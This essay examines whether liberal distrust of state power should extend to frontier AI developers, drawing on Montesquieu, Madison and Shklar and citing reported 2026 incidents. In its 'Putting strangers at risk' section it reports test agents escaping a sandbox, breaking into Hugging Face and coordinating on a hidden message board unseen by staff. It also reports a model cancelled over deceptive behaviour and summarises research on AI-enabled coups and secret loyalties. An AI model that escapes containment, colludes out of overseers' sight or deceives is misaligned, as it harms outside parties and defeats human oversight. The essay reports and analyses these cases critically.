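# Should Liberal Distrust of State Power Extend to Private AI Developers?

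## Why do liberals distrust power, and why has the state been the main target?

Liberalism is a family of political views that treats individual freedom as the main purpose of politics. Liberals disagree about many things, including how much a government should own, spend or regulate. But most of them suspect that people who hold power over others tend to misuse it, so they think a free society should limit that power whatever its holders intend. For about three centuries, liberals have directed this suspicion mostly at the state, meaning the government and its courts, police, army and tax office.

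Whether liberals should extend this distrust to some private companies is now an open question. A frontier AI developer ("developer" for short) is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and controls one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, advise and carry out tasks across many fields. A developer shapes how its model behaves and decides who may use it and on what terms. It has no army, and citizens do not vote for its directors. To judge whether liberals should fear a developer as they fear a government, we first need to know why they came to fear governments.

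### Why good intentions are not enough

The classic statement of liberal distrust of power is in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), by the French philosopher Montesquieu. He wrote that experience shows "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it" and will push his authority until something stops him. He added that even virtue needs limits, which is surprising because the same book makes virtue the force that keeps a republic going. By virtue he meant love of the laws and a constant preference for the public interest over one's own, which he thought arduous and painful. A republic therefore needs good people but would be unwise to rely on their virtue for its safety. He did not think popular rule solved the problem, because in his view democratic states are not free by nature and liberty exists only where power checks power.

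In *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison explains how such a check might work (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay). Madison writes that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that if angels governed, the government would need no controls. Since humans govern humans, a constitution has to give the government enough power to control the governed and then make it control itself. Madison thought elections were the main way to make it control itself, but experience had taught him that a country also needs "auxiliary precautions".

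Madison's main precaution was to give the officials of each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. A senator who guards the Senate's powers against a president may care only about his own standing, but the public still benefits, so the scheme doesn't depend on officials being good. Their independence does have to be real, however. Madison argued that a judge whose pay the legislature can set at will is independent only in name.

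Madison also considered protecting the weak from oppressive majorities by setting up a hereditary or self-appointed authority independent of everyone. He thought this protection would be precarious at best, because the authority might side with the majority against the weak or turn against both. He preferred a large republic with so many interests and religious sects that a majority would seldom combine for an unjust purpose. His objection to an independent authority applies to anyone who offers to hold great power on behalf of everyone else, even if the offer is sincere.

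In the twentieth century the political theorist Judith Shklar gave this line of thought its modern name, the liberalism of fear. She meant that liberal politics should first prevent cruelty and the fear it causes, above all when those who govern inflict it. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), she assumed that anyone able to govern people can also hurt and terrorise them, and concluded that "no amount of benevolence can ever suffice to protect an unarmed population". If a kind ruler turns cruel, or dies and is succeeded by a cruel one, people without any means of defence can only hope. The defences Shklar had in mind were laws and institutions rather than guns, and she wanted a liberal society to build suspicion permanently into its institutions so that it would not depend on the public mood.

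Kant had worried that people who put happiness first might reasonably choose a kindly despot over freedom. Shklar conceded that one can easily imagine people looking forward to comfort without political responsibility, but replied that the liberalism of fear cannot indulge in such fantasies. Fear itself also does damage. As Edward Hall (2023) reconstructs her position in *Complacent and Conservative?*, systematic fear leaves people too paralysed and demeaned to make effective decisions about their own lives.

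So a power can do harm even when its holder doesn't use it. Montesquieu defined political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself safe, which requires a government under which no one need fear another. Political theorists in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) call the opposite condition domination: being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never does. Samantha Ashenden and Andreas Hess explain that on this view liberty is incompatible with dependence or mastery, which distinguishes it from the more familiar idea of freedom as being left alone. For republicans, a slave whose gentle master leaves him alone for years is still unfree. Hall warns against overstating the similarity between republicans and Shklar, because many republicans hope the people can direct the state as a partner and she did not.

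Montesquieu, Madison and Shklar can all grant that a decent ruler will do less harm than a vicious one while he lasts, but they argue that the ruled cannot rely on a ruler's good intentions. Their argument still allows for coercive government. Hall points out that Shklar accepted some fear for the sake of peace and security, and objected to force that was arbitrary, unexpected, unnecessary or unlicensed. Some critics on the left, including the historians Samuel Moyn and Katrina Forrester, complain that a politics so focused on avoiding the worst leaves little room for improving anything. Hall thinks they misread Shklar, and the texts he cites seem to support him, since she wanted institutions that would let the weak act freely as well as protect them from torture.

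### The usual remedies

Liberals have settled on a fairly stable set of protections, all of which can work under mediocre or bad rulers.

Most accounts put known rules first. On Hall's reading of Shklar, officials may coerce people only through established legal procedures that people can understand, and only in proportion to the threat. People can then work out in advance which actions will lead officials to coerce them. Montesquieu likewise wrote that nobody should have to do what the law does not require, or refrain from what it permits.

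Rules do little if the same people write, enforce and interpret them, so liberals also divide power. Montesquieu separated lawmaking, enforcement and judging. He warned that a judge who also legislates could make up the law to fit the defendant, leaving life and liberty open to arbitrary control, and that a judge who also commands the police could act like an oppressor. Madison added a division between the national government and the American states, so that each could restrain the other.

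Enforceable rights let individuals put these protections to use. Shklar described rights as legal powers rather than gifts of God or nature. In her account, citizens can use them, alone or together, to defend themselves against threats backed by force, so rights are another way to spread power. Such rights depend on the other protections. For example, someone who sues the government needs a judge whom the government cannot dismiss for ruling against it.

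Two further remedies come from outside the state. Independent groups, such as churches, unions, newspapers and professional associations, can organise resistance that a lone citizen could not. A watchful public notices abuse and objects to it. Shklar thought that only a distrustful population could be relied on to protect its rights, so she differed from people who regard trust in institutions as the normal sign of a healthy society.

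The remedies can fail or be abused, because every check is itself a power that somebody holds. Madison considered giving the president an absolute veto, but worried that a timid president would not use it when he should and that a treacherous one would abuse it. Dividing power also slows a government down, even when it is trying to do good. Liberals have generally accepted this because they think an unchecked government can do far more harm than a slow one.

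### Why the state

Madison wrote that his method of setting rival interests against each other could be found in all human affairs, "private as well as public". Montesquieu wrote of "every man" who holds power and made no exception for merchants or landlords. Yet liberals had reasons for spending most of their effort on government.

The plainest reason for distrusting the state is its organised force. In a 1989 essay that Peter Levine quotes in *four tendencies in liberalism*, Shklar described government as an "inequality of military, police, and persuasive power". Hall reports her view that cruelty and oppression have many sources, but that governments create overwhelmingly more of the fear that destroys freedom than anyone else does. The poor and the weak usually suffer most, but the inequality between rulers and ruled gives everyone some reason to be afraid.

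States are also hard to leave. A customer who dislikes a shop can walk out, but a citizen who dislikes his government can only move to another state, and only if it will let him in. He may also have to give up his job, language and family life to go there.

The state has also been the main target because it claims authority over so much of life. Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism*, defines the state as a group of people with the right to exercise supreme authority within a territory, and notes that some philosophers have extended this authority to every matter that arises there. Rousseau, whom he quotes, gave the political body "absolute command" over its members. Wolff was asking whether anyone could ever be entitled to that much authority. Actual liberal states accept limits, but they are still involved in schooling, marriage, work, property, medicine and burial, and they usually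 decide for themselves where those limits fall.

Because the state holds supreme authority, people it bullies have nobody higher to turn to, whereas someone bullied by a private person can in principle go to the police or a court. This may be the best explanation for the liberal focus on the state. Liberals could worry less about private power as long as they believed that a reasonably fair state stood above it. That belief was often too optimistic, and it holds only where the state is able and willing to act.

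Liberals have focused on the state out of hope as well as fear. Levine contrasts Shklar, who feared the state, with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who looks mainly to government to secure people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Both made the relation between citizen and state the main subject of politics, so both could overlook private organisations.

### What makes power fearsome

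The reasons for singling out the state point to five features that make its power dangerous. The list is original to this report, but the reasoning behind it comes from Shklar, Montesquieu and Madison.

1. Capacity for severe harm: a court can send a person to prison for twenty years.
2. Difficulty of leaving: a worker who objects to the income tax cannot cancel it, and moving to the next town changes nothing.
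3. Breadth: the same state registers a child's birth, sets much of what she learns at school, licenses her to drive and taxes her wages.
4. Discretion without rules: an official turns down a permit and has no published standard to apply, so the applicant cannot tell what would have satisfied him.
5. Lack of remedy: a benefits office stops a family's payments by mistake, and the only appeal goes to the office that made the mistake.

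Any modern state can do severe harm, is hard to leave and has broad power. A country can soften its prisons or open its borders, but it will still have police, taxes and a territory. States differ far more in how much discretion officials have and whether people have a remedy against them, and liberal protections mostly address these two features. This is roughly how constitutional government differs from despotism. Both can imprison people, but a constitutional government must name the law the prisoner is accused of breaking and let a judge hear the case.

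The features matter most in combination. A surgeon can do severe harm, but patients can usually choose another surgeon, and a court can award damages for a botched operation. A private club can reject applicants on a whim, but rejection has few consequences for them. All five features are matters of degree, and there is no formula for weighting them. The list helps show where a power resembles the state's and where it differs.

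It also makes the question about developers more precise. Do liberals have reason to distrust the state as such, or these features wherever they occur?

There is a case for directing liberal distrust at the state in particular. Montesquieu and Shklar relied on a long record of abuse, mainly by governments. Only a state claims supreme authority, and only a state can lawfully jail people on its own say-so. Using the state to restrain private power also means strengthening the state, which a liberal should not do lightly.

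The case for the wider answer is nearly as old as liberalism. On 31 March 1776, Abigail Adams wrote to her husband John, asking the men planning American independence not to put "such unlimited power into the hands of the Husbands". She argued that all men would be tyrants if they could, and she wanted the new code of laws to restrain husbands' power. This extended the revolutionaries' reasoning about the British crown to power inside the home. The law had given husbands much of their authority, so her example is not a pure case of private power, but it suggests that the reasoning can apply beyond the state. Shklar herself, in a late lecture that Hall discusses, wanted people to be free from intimidation by "public or private agents".

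If liberal distrust applies only to the state, a developer is a business like any other. The ordinary law of contract, negligence and competition should govern it, and it is fair to consider the good character of the people who run it. If the distrust is instead a response to features of state power that others can share, a developer that has those features to a high degree needs outside checks even when its leaders mean well. How far developers have them is then a factual question.

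## What power do frontier AI developers hold over other people?

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast by CBS in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI.

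Business leaders are not normally elected, so Amodei's answer matters only if the heads of AI companies hold private power, meaning an ability, outside the state, to seriously harm other people or set rules they must live by. Developers have at least five powers that might qualify. They write the rules of conduct for widely used models, decide who gets the most capable ones, and run unreleased models for their own purposes. They can also put people who aren't their customers at risk, and they influence what governments and the public decide about AI. There is a recent example of each. The most alarming argument, that AI could let a small group seize power without much help from other people, is still a forecast.

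Another inventory, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), divides power into economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. It also treats some advanced AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because of what they do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans. It leaves open whether the systems are conscious. For a question about distrust, though, it helps to keep attention on the company, because a court can fine a company but can do little to a model except through the people who run it.

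### Writing a model's rules of conduct

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. If that figure is right, whoever decides how OpenAI's models answer questions decides it for about one in seven people alive.

OpenAI sets out many of these decisions in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Some of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users can change. For example, the model should avoid abuse by default, but it should usually comply when a user asks to be roasted. Other rules are fixed, and neither users nor the outside businesses that build products on the model can override them. For instance, the model should refuse to help a user make a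 bomb. The fixed rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority itself.

OpenAI's post also discusses a harder case than bombs, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and counts it as a violation if the model insists on an ethical justification first. This can be defended on grounds of intellectual freedom, though a public health official might well disagree. OpenAI has settled the matter for every user who doesn't change the default. The company seems aware of the problem. It says that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reason to leave a lot to users, but OpenAI still decides how much to leave to them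 and can change its mind.

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. A group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. The company compares the document to a written constitution supplemented by case law. The comparison is partly fair because published rules let people predict and criticise what the model will do, which reduces the discretion that makes people fear power. But OpenAI writes the rules, trains the model to follow them and settles the hard cases, so it combines the three functions Montesquieu wanted to separate.

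This power has limits. OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, because training can lag behind the rules, teach the wrong lesson or miss unusual situations. A refusal is also a mild penalty, since the user loses only an answer and can look for it elsewhere, whereas a state that bans a book can jail people for reading it. The power's breadth stands out, though, because the same rules apply to a student's essay, a patient's question about his medicine and a company's computer code.

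### Deciding who gets the most capable systems

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra because of what it might do in the wrong hands. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that the company could not rule out that Astra could produce working "zero-day exploits" (attacks on software flaws still unknown to the software's maker) or plan and carry out entire attacks on well-defended targets. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported its release about a month later. The general version, GPT-6 Astra, refuses some cybersecurity requests, but OpenAI offers more permissive models to members of a programme called Daybreak.

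Daybreak has two tiers. Blue gives members general models adapted for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Red gives them models trained to find flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced a still stronger model for this work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Only a limited number of Red customers would get it at first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from the trade publications CyberScoop and TechCrunch.

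OpenAI has a good reason to be selective, since a model that helps a bank find a security flaw in its own systems would also help a thief. But some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can take an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that others can run it without permission) and remove its safeguards. If a small hospital applied for the stronger model and was refused, criminals might attack it anyway, and it would have to defend itself with weaker tools.

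This power matters more the further the restricted models are ahead of publicly available ones. If rivals catch up within months, the hospital has a short wait. If the gap lasts, OpenAI's choice of customers starts to look like a licensing system for part of the security profession. A liberal state that licenses surgeons has to publish its criteria and hear appeals, while a company usually faces far fewer procedural requirements when it chooses its customers.

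### Running systems that nobody else has

A developer can use its newest model before anyone else has access to it. During that time, outsiders know mostly what the company tells them about the model.

GPT-6 Cyber gives some idea of what a developer can do with such a model. The Vanguard USA reports OpenAI's claim that the model had found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser and a critical flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. OpenAI had also used it on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, at a cost of $1.2 million. Reports of the results differ: CyberScoop described exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch described patches for 948 potential issues. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who fixed them.

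For a time, one company, OpenAI, knew of ways to break into Firefox, which a great many people rely on, and it behaved as one would hope. But Firefox's users had no say in this and mostly didn't know about it. They depended on OpenAI's good conduct, and republican theorists object to that kind of dependence even when those with power treat people well.

Developers also use their models to build new ones. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was helping to write 90% of the company's code. This shows that developers can already use their models to speed up their own work, possibly before regulators or rivals have seen those models. But writing code is only part of AI research, and the figure doesn't show who decides what to build.

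Declining to release a model doesn't end this power. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour. Cancelling a release protects customers from a bad product, but it doesn't by itself limit how the company uses the model internally. CBS News noted in 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves.

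### Putting strangers at risk

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, in what was meant to be an isolated computer environment. Some ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and others on an unreleased one. While looking for the solution to a test problem, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into services including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Engadget reports that OpenAI took days to find out. OpenAI employees later said at a security conference that the agents had set up a message board and worked together on it without any human at the company knowing.

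Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test, and it could not have protected itself by refusing to buy from OpenAI. It was like a family living downwind of a chemical plant, which can't escape the fumes by taking its business elsewhere because it isn't a customer.

The breach is an odd example of power, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it. It doesn't fit the republican idea of domination neatly, since it would be strange to say OpenAI interfered at will when its staff didn't know what was happening. But the company chose which agents to run, how closely to watch them and how strong to make the barriers, and those choices determined how much risk other people bore.

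The damage was small compared with what states have done to people. By late September Hugging Face was on good enough terms with OpenAI to send a robot for a demonstration at its developer conference. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the incident, to make the model less likely to repeat it. But OpenAI admitted that its systems had got past their restrictions in several other cases, including one in which agents targeted a website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

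Customers can also use a model to harm third parties. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. The victims had to rely on Anthropic to notice the operation, which Amodei said the company had detected and shut down.

The largest risks to outsiders are harms that people at AI companies predict. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told CBS that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic researcher, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei declined to give a number and said the danger depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make. Such estimates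 have no track record to check them against, and insiders may not be good at making them. But if they are even roughly right, AI companies are exposing people who have never used a chatbot to a very serious risk, and the companies acknowledge this.

### Influencing what the public decides

Like other rich companies, AI developers can lobby officials and give money to campaigns. They can also pay for work that would otherwise fall to governments or go undone. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support security professionals who protect infrastructure such as the electrical grid and water systems. The help may be welcome, but whoever pays for it also has a say in which systems get attention first.

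Expertise may give developers more influence than money does. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essays differ greatly in length and tone, but Barkett finds that Altman and Amodei both treat advanced AI as historically inevitable, admit some risks within an optimistic story, and make their own companies seem essential to a good outcome without presenting them as businesses with something to sell. Barkett thinks such essays help create the companies' authority by making other ways of developing AI seem unrealistic to readers. The evidence is a close reading of the two essays, and Barkett grants that it can't show whether they persuaded anyone.

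A more recent example shows how widely a chief executive's opinions can spread. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, soon supported him publicly. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei also said a legally required "kill switch" for risky AI might be a good idea, but a complete ban on the technology was the wrong approach. He may be right about both, but his company has a large stake in which of these proposals is adopted.

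Liberals should be careful about treating public argument as power, because it is speech, which they have long protected. In this case Amodei was also arguing for limits on his own industry. Persuasion comes closer to power when the audience can't check the claims. A senator who distrusts an oil company's estimate of its reserves can hire a geologist, but she will have trouble finding an expert outside an AI company who has used its unreleased model. Amodei has promised to give independent evaluators permanent "employee-like" access to Anthropic's models, which would help if they are free to publish what they find.

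### Could AI replace the people a ruler needs?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that more capable AI could remove one of the oldest checks on power, a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and civil servants to carry out his decisions, and these people can refuse. A president who orders the army to close parliament, for example, needs thousands of officers and soldiers to obey, and he fails if enough of them stay in their barracks. This check doesn't depend on a constitution, so a ruler can't remove it by abolishing the constitution.

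He could do without these people if AI systems did their work. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which someone might use systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The head of an institution could staff it with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then use without detecting it. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

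Of these possibilities, a secret loyalty is the most troubling in the case of developers, because a developer would not need its own army if a government ran its forces on a model secretly loyal to that developer. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a short version of the argument, lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, along with heads of state and military officials, and says this could happen even in established democracies.

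All of this is a forecast that assumes AI can replace people across much of an army or a civil service, which nobody has yet shown. The abilities observed so far are narrower. Models have written much of a developer's code, found serious flaws in common software and cooperated without their makers noticing. Those abilities make the cyberattack part of the argument more believable, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could patrol a hostile city. The Hugging Face breach counts partly against the forecast, because a plotter needs agents that follow orders, and OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents inside a test.

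The argument may apply sooner inside the companies. Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees in late 2025, and employees can resign and speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A chief executive who needs researchers has some reason to keep them from leaving in disgust, but he will have less if models can do most of their work.

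Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They want governments to supervise developers more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Sharing the most capable systems is in tension with programmes like Daybreak, which restrict a dangerous model to a few trusted users. The restriction keeps the model away from criminals, but it also gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Sharing it with a somewhat larger group might be a sensible compromise, though someone would still have to choose the group.

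### What developers lack

Developers have no police, courts or prisons, and they can't tax anyone. Barkett notes that states draw their authority from democratic legitimacy, control of territory and ultimately coercion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have none of these. A tax office has far more power over most people's lives on most days than an AI company does.

Developers also need customers, who can switch to other models. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to CBS News, and OpenAI has said they provide more than 40% of its own. Diario Libre's *OpenAI anuncia que tiene más de 1,000 millones de usuarios activos* (2026) reports that many users are moving to cheaper and less sophisticated models, including open ones from China. In July 2026, within a month of launching its low-cost model Luna, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%. CTV News reports that OpenAI passed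 one billion active users later than it had expected, after facing more competition.

Frontier AI developers also depend on suppliers. Training and running their models takes enormous computing power, and a company that lost its supply of chips or data centres would soon fall behind. Developers are subject to the state as well. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* records that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic has no comparable means of putting pressure on him.

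This is strong evidence that developers are not states, and a reason to hesitate before calling them sovereign. But it applies to some of their powers more than others. Customers can punish a company for annoying rules or high prices, but they can do much less about a model they have never heard of. Hugging Face could not have prevented the breach by choosing different products. A court can award damages to the victim of a breach if someone discovers it and traces it to the company responsible, but in July OpenAI itself took days to notice.

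State control is also an imperfect remedy. In September 2026, CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building it, but he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by several elected governments.

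## Did Shklar confine the liberalism of fear to the state?

On balance, Judith Shklar's writings show that she did not confine the liberalism of fear to the state. She died in 1992 and never had to consider AI companies, but she wrote about private power several times, often in passing. Some passages support reading her as concerned only with the state, while others support a wider reading. However, she ranked state cruelty above every private danger, and her definitions of cruelty leave out most of what an AI developer is likely to do to anyone.

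### An essay about soldiers and police

*The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), the essay that made the phrase famous, is mostly about armed agents. Hall reports that Shklar's main target was the cruelty that "military, paramilitary, and police agents" habitually commit. She wanted liberal countries to put "the agents of coercion" on the defensive whenever they punish someone, according to The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*. She had personal reasons for this focus. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, recalls that Shklar was eleven when she and her Jewish family from Riga fled Nazism. Her friend Michael Walzer, in *On Negative Politics*, traces her politics to that escape as much as to the century's wars and revolutions.

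Yet Shklar described the purpose of liberalism without mentioning the state. She thought every adult should be able to make as many effective decisions as possible "without fear or favor", so long as everyone else can do the same. A tenant who is too frightened of her landlord to report a gas leak lacks this freedom, even though her landlord isn't an official. Shklar also took the basic units of politics to be "the weak and the powerful" rather than citizens and governments.

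Shklar's clearest remark on private power in the essay comes in an argument with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin defended negative liberty, or freedom from interference by other people, which he often pictured as a set of open doors. Shklar replied that no door is open where "public and private intimidation prevail". Keeping doors open requires institutions and, as Hall quotes her, many groups with real political power and an end to the kinds of inequality that expose people to oppression. She valued voluntary associations partly because they can check powerful private bodies as well as governments.

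Shklar's defence of private property follows the same reasoning. The UnPopulist contrasts it with John Locke's, in which people own their bodies and therefore own whatever they mix their labour with. Shklar treated property as a policy, which the law leaves to owners' discretion because this limits government, divides social power and makes individuals more independent. She added that property "cannot be unlimited", since the law creates it and it serves a public purpose, "the dispersion of power".

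This gives AI developers limited protection. As long as many companies own capable models, their property helps keep one government from controlling the technology. If a single company came to own most of the world's capacity to run these models, a follower of Locke would mainly ask whether it had acquired its chips and data fairly. Shklar would have to ask whether its property still dispersed power, and if it didn't, she would have no objection in principle to limiting that property.

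Shklar insisted that liberals separate public from private life, but she cared more that they draw a line than where they draw it. Her insistence therefore does not settle whether a company should be free from public oversight. A legislature could treat a developer's safety tests as public business, leave its product design and hiring private, and still maintain the distinction.

### Private intimidation in the 1991 lecture

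On 23 January 1991 Shklar gave a lecture at Colorado College called "Rights in the Liberal Tradition". The college's press published it the following year, but neither of the University of Chicago Press's posthumous collections of her essays included it, and Hall says most theorists who write about the liberalism of fear have ignored it. In the lecture she spelled out what she had only touched on in 1989.

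She still called organised cruelty by governments the great political evil. But she now wanted liberals to restrain every source of "avoidable fear", including private ones. She objected to any concentration of social power that makes people afraid of losing "employment, health and education". She did not ask for equal wealth. On Hall's reading, she thought economic inequality tends to produce intimidation, and that a society should reduce it where it can without risking worse public cruelty.

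Shklar also distinguished the liberalism of fear from what she called the liberalism of legal security, whose supporters want predictable law and safe property and don't think either requires democracy. A town's only large employer might break no law but let it be known that anyone who campaigns for the wrong candidate for mayor will not find work. A liberal of legal security would have little to object to, but Shklar would have had a good deal, because the townspeople can't act on their political opinions without fear.

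Hall makes a good case that the lecture reflects views Shklar had long held. In her first book, *After Utopia* (1957), Shklar attacked liberals who blamed every political disaster on economic planning. In *Legalism* (1964), she faulted the classical liberals for assuming that whatever lies outside government is free and whatever government does is oppressive. She argued for decades with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in her account expected almost any tampering with the free market to end in tyranny. Hall was defending Shklar against critics on the left and so had reason to stress these passages, but the quotations are explicit enough without his commentary.

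A sentence in Shklar's *Ordinary Vices* helps to explain how she could hold these views and still write mostly about government. She described justice as a set of legal arrangements for restraining cruelty, especially by those with the "instruments of intimidation closest at hand". She then turned immediately to limited government, because governments had most of those instruments. That reason for focusing on government could weaken if other people acquired such instruments.

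### Three cases and two definitions of cruelty

Shklar considered cruelty the worst vice, so whether her liberalism of fear extends to companies depends largely on what counts as cruelty. Someone can want people to be free from private intimidation without calling a company cruel.

Hall sets out two definitions of cruelty from Shklar's work. Her 1984 definition was the "wilful inflicting of physical pain" on someone weaker, with the aim of making the victim anguished and afraid. In 1989 she defined it as "the deliberate infliction of physical, and secondarily emotional, pain" by stronger people or groups on weaker ones, for some purpose of their own. The later definition includes emotional pain, and the purpose no longer has to be fear. Under both definitions, cruelty is intentional and its victim is weaker than whoever inflicts it.

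Suppose a manager at an AI company tells a researcher that she will lose her job, and with it her visa, if she talks to a Senate committee. Under the 1984 definition this isn't cruelty, because nobody causes her physical pain. Under the 1989 definition it may be, since the manager is the stronger party, acts deliberately and wants her silence. The answer depends on the word "secondarily". If Shklar meant that emotional pain counts for less, the threat is a lesser form of cruelty, but if she meant only emotional pain that accompanies physical pain, it isn't cruelty at all. The question matters less in practice, because in the lecture Shklar's own example of what is wrong with concentrated social power is the fear of losing employment.

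Suppose a blind man uses an AI service to read his post, fill in forms and check the labels on his medicine. One morning the developer's automated fraud filter closes his account by mistake, and nobody answers his emails. He may suffer a good deal, but neither definition applies because no one meant him to. If the company had instead cut him off deliberately, to make him withdraw a complaint, that might well be cruel under the 1989 definition, though his morning would be no worse. Shklar's definitions depend heavily on the stronger party's intentions, which the weaker party often can't find out.

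The lecture helps him more, because Shklar objected there to power that exposes people to the fear of deprivation, whether or not anyone intends it. But her objection applies only if the service is essential. If he can quickly get the same help from another company, the developer has treated him badly but doesn't have much power over him.

Finally, suppose a company sets an AI agent to collect data and leaves it unsupervised over a weekend. The agent breaks into a hospital's scheduling system, the system crashes, and a patient waits two days in pain for an operation. Unlike the researcher and the blind man, the patient suffers physically, and is far weaker than the company. But the company was only careless. It didn't choose to hurt anyone and had nothing to gain from the pain, and neither definition counts carelessness as cruelty. OpenAI's agents raised the same difficulty, though with much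 less suffering, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Liberals should keep the requirement of intention, because without it cruelty would just mean harm, and a bus driver who braked too hard would be cruel. Hall admits that the definitions aren't precise. Shklar left it unclear whether a failed attempt to cause pain is cruel, and public health officials sometimes cause pain for a political end without being cruel (compulsory vaccination might be an example). Hall thinks some looseness is useful because new forms of cruelty will appear. That seems right, and it allows the definitions to cover cruelty that uses software, as when a debt collector sets a model to torment people until they pay.

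Invernizzi sets a higher bar for public cruelty, the political form of the vice. She looks for a structural inequality of power; the involvement of institutions, laws or public authorities; arbitrary or unnecessary suffering; and fear that becomes a general political condition. Her main example is immigration enforcement in the United States under President Trump. Developers clearly meet the first condition, and a large company is an institution of a sort, but there is little sign that people fear OpenAI enough to watch what they say.

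The nearest thing to a general fear of developers is the fear of losing work to AI. This fear fits Shklar's words about employment surprisingly well, but it less clearly fits her reasoning, because she was objecting to concentrated power. If ten thousand small firms sold the same software, many of the same jobs would disappear and people would be just as worried. Her objection covers only the part of this fear that comes from a few companies being able to decide how fast jobs disappear, and nobody knows how large that part is.

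### Does a wider idea of fear lose its point?

On the narrow reading of Shklar, liberals should reserve the liberalism of fear for the state. Her view that governments are by far the largest source of fear supports this reading. A company closing an account does not compare with secret police taking people from their homes.

Another argument for a strict version of the liberalism of fear is that it keeps the doctrine clear. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, whom Hall quotes, wrote in 2009 that the liberalism of fear suits times and places where people lack basic physical and psychological security. He warned that the more its supporters pack into it, the harder it becomes to tell apart from other kinds of liberalism. Sangiovanni was criticising the doctrine, not defending a strict version of it, but a strict follower of Shklar can borrow his point. If "fear" covers torture, redundancy and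 a closed account, liberals who make preventing fear their priority have very little guidance on what to do first.

Shklar's statement that liberalism "must restrict itself to politics" and to restraining "potential abusers of power" does not support the narrow reading. As *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance* explains, she was contrasting politics with general ethical instruction, so she was telling liberals not to preach. The phrase "potential abusers of power" fits a chief executive as well as a general.

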